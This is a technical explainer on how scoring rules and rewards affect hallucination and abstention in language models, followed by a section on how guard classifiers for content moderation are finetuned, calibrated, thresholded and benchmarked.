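This argument about incentives doesn't prove that benchmarks caused any particular model to guess. But scoring by accuracy can rank the less reliable of two models higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, though it made almost four times as many errors.

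When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. So its accuracy was initially lower than o4-mini's because it withheld guesses, not because it had less information.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

Guessing stops paying at low confidence if errors cost points. With a penalty of 1, a guess at 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. More generally, if p is the probability of being right and L is the penalty for an error, answering earns an average of

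p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, we set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold, t | Penalty, L | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

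The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

Giving partial credit for abstaining works just as well as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error, which is the penalty above. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to subtracting 3 points for an error.

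Some exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also used such penalties. Candidates know the rule, so they can decide when to guess. Most hallucination tests for language models apply a penalty without mentioning it in the question, so the model has no basis for choosing a threshold.

No single threshold suits every question, because a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for matters much less than one about how many people an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something.

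### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's questions. They wanted to know whether the scoring rule would favor a simple method of reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise.

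The results under ordinary grading are below. The error rates follow from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Correct, unaided | Correct, with check | Wrong, unaided | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. But it also discarded some correct answers, which lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

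When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.02.

The small gains at a penalty of 0 are partly due to a change in the method. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the check also improved scores when the question didn't include the rule, so most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rule also helped the unaided models, which adjusted to it. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's unaided score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule.

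The models usually abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, while a program that always output "I don't know" would have scored 0. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models were therefore overconfident, even when given the penalty for errors.

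### Training with a reward for abstaining

A scoring rule in the prompt relies on what a model has already learned, whereas *TruthRL* builds the rule into training. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident. The researchers also trained comparison models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. A guess at 30% confidence earns −0.4 on average under both rewards, but abstaining earns −1 under the binary reward, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being correct.

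The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one of four answers is correct, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". With *TruthRL*'s reward, the average is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25, so the correct answer and the abstention are both above average and become more likely. The binary reward gives the abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer, so the average is −0.5 and training discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers.

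If two of the four answers were correct and one was wrong, the average reward under *TruthRL* would be +0.25 and the abstention would become less likely. Abstaining becomes more likely on a question exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives all of them −1, so the model learns nothing from that group.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already instruction-tuned, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents that the model could consult. The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG.

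| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Abstained, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| RLHF | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
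| *TruthRL* reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two reinforcement learning rewards differ only in how they score an abstention, so they give the cleanest comparison. The binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Making abstention neutral lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points and cut errors by half or more. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the binary-reward model was wrong nearly every time, while the neutral-reward model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%.

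Plain supervised finetuning increased hallucination in both settings. It improved Llama's accuracy only with documents, although *TruthRL* describes it as improving accuracy. Without documents, accuracy fell by 11 points and errors rose by 27. This is probably because supervised finetuning trains the model to output the reference answer even when it has no information that would lead to it. This can teach the model to always answer, even though it can't reliably learn thousands of new facts this way.

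RLHF did better than supervised finetuning on CRAG, but the gains didn't carry over to other questions answered without documents. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's error rate without documents rose from 53.1% to 57.8% after RLHF. *TruthRL* instead lowered it to 20.5%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. With *TruthRL*, Qwen's error rate fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its accuracy also fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

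Developers can also teach abstention with supervised finetuning by changing the labels. In a method called R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". This reduced errors on CRAG, but Llama learned to abstain far too often. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained 91.3% of the time and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% before. The model trained with *TruthRL*'s reward solved 84.6%.

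The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, which is a fairly direct test of the threshold rule. If abstaining earns *a*, a correct answer +1 and a wrong answer −1, then answering has the higher expected reward only when confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining thus give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With documents, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG rose with the reward as expected, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and its error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

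*TruthRL* concludes that the neutral reward is best, but its main measure, accuracy minus the error rate, uses the same weights as that reward. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a +0.5 reward for abstaining would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The right reward depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which training can't determine. Both models were also small. Other language models graded the answers, though three graders gave similar results.

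### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained for one threshold is less useful to someone who needs another. Training can instead teach the model to answer and state its confidence, so that users can apply their own threshold. The reward then has to favor honest statements of confidence.

Some obvious penalties don't encourage a model to report its confidence accurately. Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reporting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but reporting 0% gives only 0.30, so the model would do better to understate its confidence.

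Squaring the distance fixes this. The result is the Brier score, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability. If that probability is p and the model reports q, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model can't reduce the last term by changing its report, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. If the true probability is 30%, the penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.57 for reporting 90%.

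The Brier score can't be the whole reward, though, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, it scores p − p × (1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues found that an ordinary right-or-wrong reward made stated confidence less accurate, while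 their reward made it much more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic rule instead. An answer given with confidence q scores ln q if it is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, much like cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. This rule is also proper, but it has no lower limit, so it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. That makes it risky to add to a reward for correct answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The guarantee Damani and colleagues prove covers only bounded scoring rules.

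Neither reward teaches a model when to withhold an answer. A model could give a made-up birthday and correctly add that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues consider such statements unnatural, and some readers will ignore the warning. A developer could replace answers with "I don't know" when the stated confidence is below a threshold, but would still have to choose the threshold.

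### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often released models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. As in *TruthRL*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

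The test also produces a "hallucination rate". Of the model's responses that were not correct, it is the percentage that were wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. The rate is easy to misread, because a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are false.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Google's models guessed much less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort, but Google's ran at high effort.

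We can estimate how often each model was right and wrong from the net scores, which were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Score with penalty of 0 | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |

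Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. It would rank first on accuracy alone, while Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

Guessing has become less common in some model families. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The DeepLearning.AI article *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original test. Net scores have also risen. When the test appeared, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable with the current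 ones.

The hallucination rates that developers publish can measure something entirely different from those of outside evaluators. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and then changed it to 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model.

These figures don't show how the models were trained. A reward that favors abstention over error would be expected to produce a low rate like Gemini 4 Argon's, but other training data or standing instructions could also produce it. Instructions alone can have a very large effect. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, as Artificial Analysis defines it, was about 25% when the model received only the question and about 98% when the prompt offered credit only for correct answers.

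## How a language model is finetuned as a classifier

Classifier finetuning limits a model's output to a fixed list of labels, so grading an answer only requires comparing it with the annotator's label. Open-ended answers are harder to grade when a question has many acceptable answers. A guard model that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" can't make up a fact, such as someone's birthday, but it can still learn to base its choice on the wrong features of the text.

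### From a content policy to labeled examples

Developers first write a content policy, and what it bans depends on where they will use the classifier. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X, which allows consensual adult content if it is properly labeled, and some Reddit communities, which restrict sexual content. The same post can therefore be "safe" on one site and "unsafe" on another.

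The next step is to collect texts and label them according to the policy. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this to build a guard model for finance, medicine and law, using 13 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, plus one for harmless text. Three language models from different developers each wrote out their reasoning and assigned a category to every example. The researchers discarded an example if the three models chose three different categories, even if all three judged it harmful. This rule removed 4.8% of the generated specialist examples. It makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes some borderline cases of the kind that the classifier will still have to label in use.

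Specialist texts are hard to label because harmful ones can use ordinary wording. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Choi and colleagues cite a request for ways to obscure high haircuts. It contains no alarming words, but an answer could help someone misstate what assets are worth. They had experts in each field label the 2,275 test examples.

Labels are partly a matter of judgment, even with detailed instructions. When Ding and colleagues had a language model propose a category and one of five severity levels for each text, its labels matched those of human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

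### Two designs and one loss

A pretrained model turns a text into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. Its last layer uses them to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 scores. To make a classifier, developers can replace this layer with a new one that computes one score for each label. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The new layer usually starts with random parameters, so the model's labels are arbitrary before finetuning.

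The other design keeps the original layer and compares its scores for the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" after a prompt that asks whether the text is safe. If these scores are z_safe and z_unsafe, the probability that the text is unsafe is

exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The classification score is calculated from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and ignores all other tokens. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 60%, "unsafe" 20% and other words the remaining 20%, the text counts as 25% likely to be unsafe (20 / 80). Because the model has already learned something about the two words in pretraining, it may classify fairly well before any finetuning. It can also then name a category or explain its decision, which a newly added classification layer can't do.

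In both designs, the loss for each example is

−ln p(correct label | text)

Suppose the text is "how to kill a mosquito", the correct label is "safe", and the model's scores are 0.5 for "unsafe" and −0.5 for "safe". The softmax gives "unsafe" 73% and "safe" 27%, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The gradient for each score is again the probability minus the target, which is +0.73 for "unsafe" and −0.73 for "safe". A step of size 1 lowers the "unsafe" score to −0.23 and raises the "safe" score to 0.23. This raises the probability of "safe" to 61% and lowers the loss to 0.49.

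### One label per text

A base model learns from about 1,000 predictions in a 1,000-token document, while a classifier learns from only one prediction, the document's label. A choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information, so the labels of 40,000 examples carry at most 5 kilobytes in total.

Preference tuning also gets only one judgment from each comparison, but it uses that judgment to raise or lower the probabilities of the tokens in the answers, which changes what the model writes. Classifier finetuning doesn't require the model to predict any part of the text it classifies.

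Finetuning can work with so little information because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. If it was trained on a lot of text about crime and violence, the labels mainly connect what it has learned to the categories in the policy. But the loss depends only on the label's probability, so the model can reduce the loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the label.

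### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Suppose 100 training messages contain the word "kill", and annotators labeled 95 of them "unsafe" and five "safe", perhaps because those five were about mosquitoes or weeds. A classifier that relied only on that word would minimize its loss by giving all 100 messages a 95% probability of being unsafe. Its average loss on them would be only 0.20, but it would flag "how to kill a mosquito" with 95% confidence.

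A classifier that distinguished people from pests could reduce the loss on these 100 messages to almost 0. But that would lower the average loss over all 1,000 messages by only 0.02, so training only weakly pushes the classifier to learn the difference.

A shortcut also weakens the training signal for learning anything better. When the model gives an unsafe message a 50% probability of being unsafe, the prediction error is 0.5. Once the model has learned to raise that probability to 95% because of the word "kill", the error is 0.05, and the signal for learning from the rest of the message is only a tenth as strong. A base model is trained to predict each next word, so it would still have to learn to predict "mosquito" after "how to kill a".

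Guard models make this kind of mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on harmless prompts with unsafe-looking wording, including the mosquito question. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 23% of these prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, although it also learned from labels. So the objective allows shortcuts but doesn't make them inevitable. If the training data contained enough harmless uses of "kill", treating the word as a sign of an unsafe prompt would increase the training loss.

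A guard model that should judge only a chatbot's response can also rely on the user's prompt, since harmful responses usually follow harmful prompts. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. It barely changed for NVIDIA's NemoGuard and Google's ShieldGemma because they use separate templates for judging prompts and responses, a clearer input format that solved most of the problem without a new training objective.

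### Choosing a threshold

The default threshold for flagging a message is a probability of 50%, but that is only right if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs C. If a message has probability p of being harmful, leaving it alone costs p × C on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is better when

p > 1/(1 + C)

The threshold should be 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 75% if a miss is only a third as bad. By the same reasoning, the penalty for wrong answers determines when a chatbot should abstain.

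The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Developers often choose the threshold by experiment instead. They try many thresholds on a validation set, labeled examples that they kept out of training, and pick the one with the best result. A common measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

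F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a guard model flags 59 messages, including 40 of the 50 that are harmful, its precision is 68%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.73. Researchers often report F1 multiplied by 100. F1 depends on how common harmful messages are, so scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

### Changing confidence without changing the ranking

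Finetuning can make a classifier overconfident. Even after the classifier labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further by moving the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" further apart. This makes the classifier's probabilities more extreme even if it gets no better at classifying new messages.

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence by dividing every score by the same number, T, before the softmax. Developers choose the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on validation examples and leave the model's parameters unchanged. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The table shows the effect on four hypothetical messages.

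| Message | Score for "unsafe" minus score for "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" at T = 1 | Probability of "unsafe" at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 4 | 98% | 88% |
| "How to kill a mosquito" | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Veiled threat | −1 | 27% | 38% |
| Cake recipe | −3 | 5% | 18% |

With two labels, the messages keep the same order at any T, so AUROC doesn't change. Decisions at a threshold of 50% don't change either. At 90%, the classifier would flag the open threat before scaling but not after, so developers need to adjust any threshold they chose before scaling.

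Temperature scaling can't fix the shortcut, because the mosquito question scores above the veiled threat at every temperature. Any threshold that catches the threat will also flag the question. If a model is overconfident about one kind of message and underconfident about another, a single temperature can't correct both errors.

### Why a new policy needs new labels

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to learn the rules of a content policy from what the texts labeled "unsafe" have in common, because it is never given the policy itself. If developers change the rules, they have to retrain the classifier.

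Suppose a gaming forum decides to ban posts about cheating. The old training data labels such posts "safe", so the classifier gives them the same low scores as harmless posts. Lowering the threshold to catch them would also flag many harmless posts. The forum needs examples labeled under the new rule, and it has to relabel any old examples that the rule affects.

A change in strictness seems easier to handle with a new threshold, and Ding and colleagues tested this. They built a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. Human annotators checked and corrected a severity level for each, from benign to extreme. The strict setting counts everything above benign as harmful, the moderate setting counts everything above low severity, and the loose setting counts everything above moderate severity. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each existing guard model in each setting.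 The table gives F1 scores for the prompts. The scores for flagging every prompt follow from the proportion of prompts at each severity level.

| Method | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, with the rules in its prompt | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
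| FlexGuard, preset thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 in the strict setting, where half the prompts are harmful, and 67.1 in the loose one, where a quarter are. Ding and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model is brittle, but the smaller share of harmful prompts could cause a similar drop by itself. A classifier that missed 20% of harmful prompts and flagged 20% of harmless ones in both settings would fall from 80.0 to 66.7. Comparing models within a setting is more informative. In the strict setting, Llama Guard 3 did no better than flagging every prompt, even with a threshold chosen for the task.

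### A score for severity

FlexGuard, the guard model that Ding and colleagues propose, gives each text a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. For strict moderation, developers can flag texts that score at least 20, with the threshold rising to 40 for moderate and 60 for loose moderation. They can also tune these thresholds on labeled examples.

FlexGuard's training scores came from a language model that rated each text according to written severity levels. These ratings sometimes contradicted the text's original "safe" or "unsafe" label, so the researchers rescaled them to 0–40 for texts labeled safe and 40–100 for texts labeled unsafe. A rating of 50 became 20 if the label was "safe" and 70 if it was "unsafe". The researchers first trained FlexGuard to reproduce the reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right category and getting close to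 the target score.

Most of the improvement came from labels that carried more information, not from changing the output to a continuous score. When the researchers trained the model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels alone, its average F1 on prompts over the three settings was 64.3. Replacing the labels with random scores, high for unsafe texts and low for safe ones, raised it only to 64.6. Using the rescaled severity ratings raised it to 77.9, and the full method reached 81.8.

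FlexGuard had an advantage on this test because the severity levels used to label the test also guided FlexGuard's training. On five public sets of prompts with their original labels, its average F1 was 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard's in its less strict mode. A severity score also can't adapt to every new policy. The gaming forum would still need new labels to enforce its ban on cheating posts, because those posts would score low on violence, hate and the other harms FlexGuard learned to rate.

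### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a text as input, reason about how the policy applies and output a decision. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for these models.

These models still learn from labeled examples. OpenAI trained the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based with reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. Unlike a conventional classifier, the model receives the policy as input, so it can learn to apply written rules instead of memorizing the decisions that one set of rules produces.

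OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each text came with several policies, and a model got credit only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The 120b model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts and the 20b model on 43.6%. The models they were built from scored about 32%, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These figures look low partly because one wrong classification loses all credit for a text. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

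OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reasoning about every message is also slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant messages, and its reasoning tool then examines only those.

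A model doesn't necessarily use the policy in its prompt. One way to check is to delete only the rule that a message breaks, which should change the correct label to "safe". *LPG* (2026) reports that DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to take a policy as input, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases when tested this way. A smaller general model, Qwen3-4B, switched in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard may have learned another shortcut, recognizing content that is usually banned. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general models and five guard models that accept custom policies, and also found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or a policy defined new concepts.

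### Asking which label explains the text

The guard model in Lek and colleagues' study, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the usual question. It compares how probable the text is if the label is "unsafe" with how probable it is if the label is "safe":

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

A positive s means that the text is more likely given the label "unsafe" than given the other label. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is unsafe as 1/(1 + e^−s).

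Every word can now affect the decision. As a simplified example, suppose "how to kill a" is 7.4 times as probable in an unsafe message as in a safe one, which adds ln 7.4, or about 2, to the score. Suppose the next word, "mosquito", is 20 times as probable in a safe message as in an unsafe one, which subtracts ln 20, or about 3. The total is −1, and the probability that the message is unsafe is 27%.

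LLaDA-Guard estimates these probabilities with a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides. It hides 15% of the text, measures how well it predicts the hidden tokens under each label, and averages the results over three random choices of what to hide. This takes six calculations per text, compared with one for an ordinary guard model.

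Its training loss has two parts. One is the usual cross-entropy on the label, with the probability calculated from s. The other rewards the model for predicting the text given the correct label, so the model can learn from the rest of the text as well as from the label. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples in less than seven hours on one graphics processor.

They compared it with other guard models on datasets they had not used for training. F1 is averaged over six datasets and expected calibration error (ECE) over seven. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking wording that each model flagged.

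| Guard model | F1 | ECE | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 0.088 | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 0.109 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 0.138 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 0.095 | 5% |

LLaDA-Guard matched WildGuard's F1 while flagging about half as many harmless prompts, and its calibration was the best of the 13 models tested. Its F1 lead over Qwen3Guard is less meaningful because Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which flags borderline content. In its less strict mode, Qwen3Guard averages 87.4 on the same six datasets, according to scores from Ding and colleagues. Even in strict mode, Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. The reported calibration figures don't include temperature scaling, which might have narrowed LLaDA-Guard's calibration lead.

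It isn't clear how much the objective contributed, because the guard models also differ in their base models and training data. When Lek and colleagues had LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly, its average F1 fell by about 4 points. But they hadn't trained it to do that, so the lower score doesn't show how well it would have done with that training. A fairer test would train two copies of the same base model on the same examples, one with each objective.

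### What narrow training leaves out

A guard model may become good at one kind of decision and lose the ability to do related work. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from a security team at Alibaba, tested this on the company's own moderation tasks, which included identifying insults, answering multiple-choice questions about safety rules, finding the names of political figures and reviewing user posts. The table gives overall scores out of 100 on two groups of tasks.

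| Model | Moderation knowledge and skills | Business tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 73.71 | 67.57 |
| Yuvion-8B | 82.38 | 82.72 |

The zeros probably don't mean that the guard models can't recognize an insult, since even random guesses would earn some points on a multiple-choice test. The scoring counts only the output fields that each task requires, so a model that outputs "unsafe" when the task requires a category or a name would score zero. If that is what happened, narrow training mainly took away these models' ability to follow a new instruction.

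The Alibaba team was also presenting a rival model, and its tests used the company's own data. On public tests designed for guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B won 58.2% of its pairwise comparisons with other models, while Yuvion-8B won 54.1%. The general model, Qwen3-8B, averaged an F1 of only 17.6 on public guard tests. So finetuning can make a model much better at the task its labels cover but much less useful for other tasks.

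*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) gives clearer evidence that the skill itself doesn't always transfer. In its test, models had to judge whether an AI agent's actions complied with a policy. Llama Guard 3 was right 42.5% of the time, with an F1 of 0.60, almost the same as if it had flagged everything. Llama Guard 2 was right 57.5% of the time, with an F1 close to 0, as if it had flagged nothing. Large general models were right more than 88% of the time. This paper also presents a competing guard model, but the Llama Guard results are harder to attribute to the wrong output format.

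Training a model to apply content policies doesn't seem to make its factual answers more reliable. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on SimpleQA's short factual questions without web search. The larger model answered 82.2% of them incorrectly, up from 78.2% for the model it was built from, while the smaller model answered 89.6% incorrectly, down from 91.4%.

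## How reliable harm classifiers are

Published scores for harm classifiers are hard to compare because each test has its own content policy and examples. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested ten models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks. Roughly half the items are harmful. They include prompts, chatbot replies, online conversations and statements about social groups. One benchmark, XSTest, mixes harmless prompts that sound alarming with similar prompts that are harmful.

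Six of the models are general-purpose chat models and four are guard models. The general-purpose models chose between answer A, which flags the item, and answer B, which doesn't. Hu measured their confidence by the probability they gave to the chosen letter.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

The table shows the results for the six general-purpose models, plus gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that Hu ran for reference.

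| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.146 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

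Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini differ by only 2 percentage points in accuracy, but Gemma flagged almost five times as many harmless items, and gpt-4.1-mini missed more than three times as many harmful ones.

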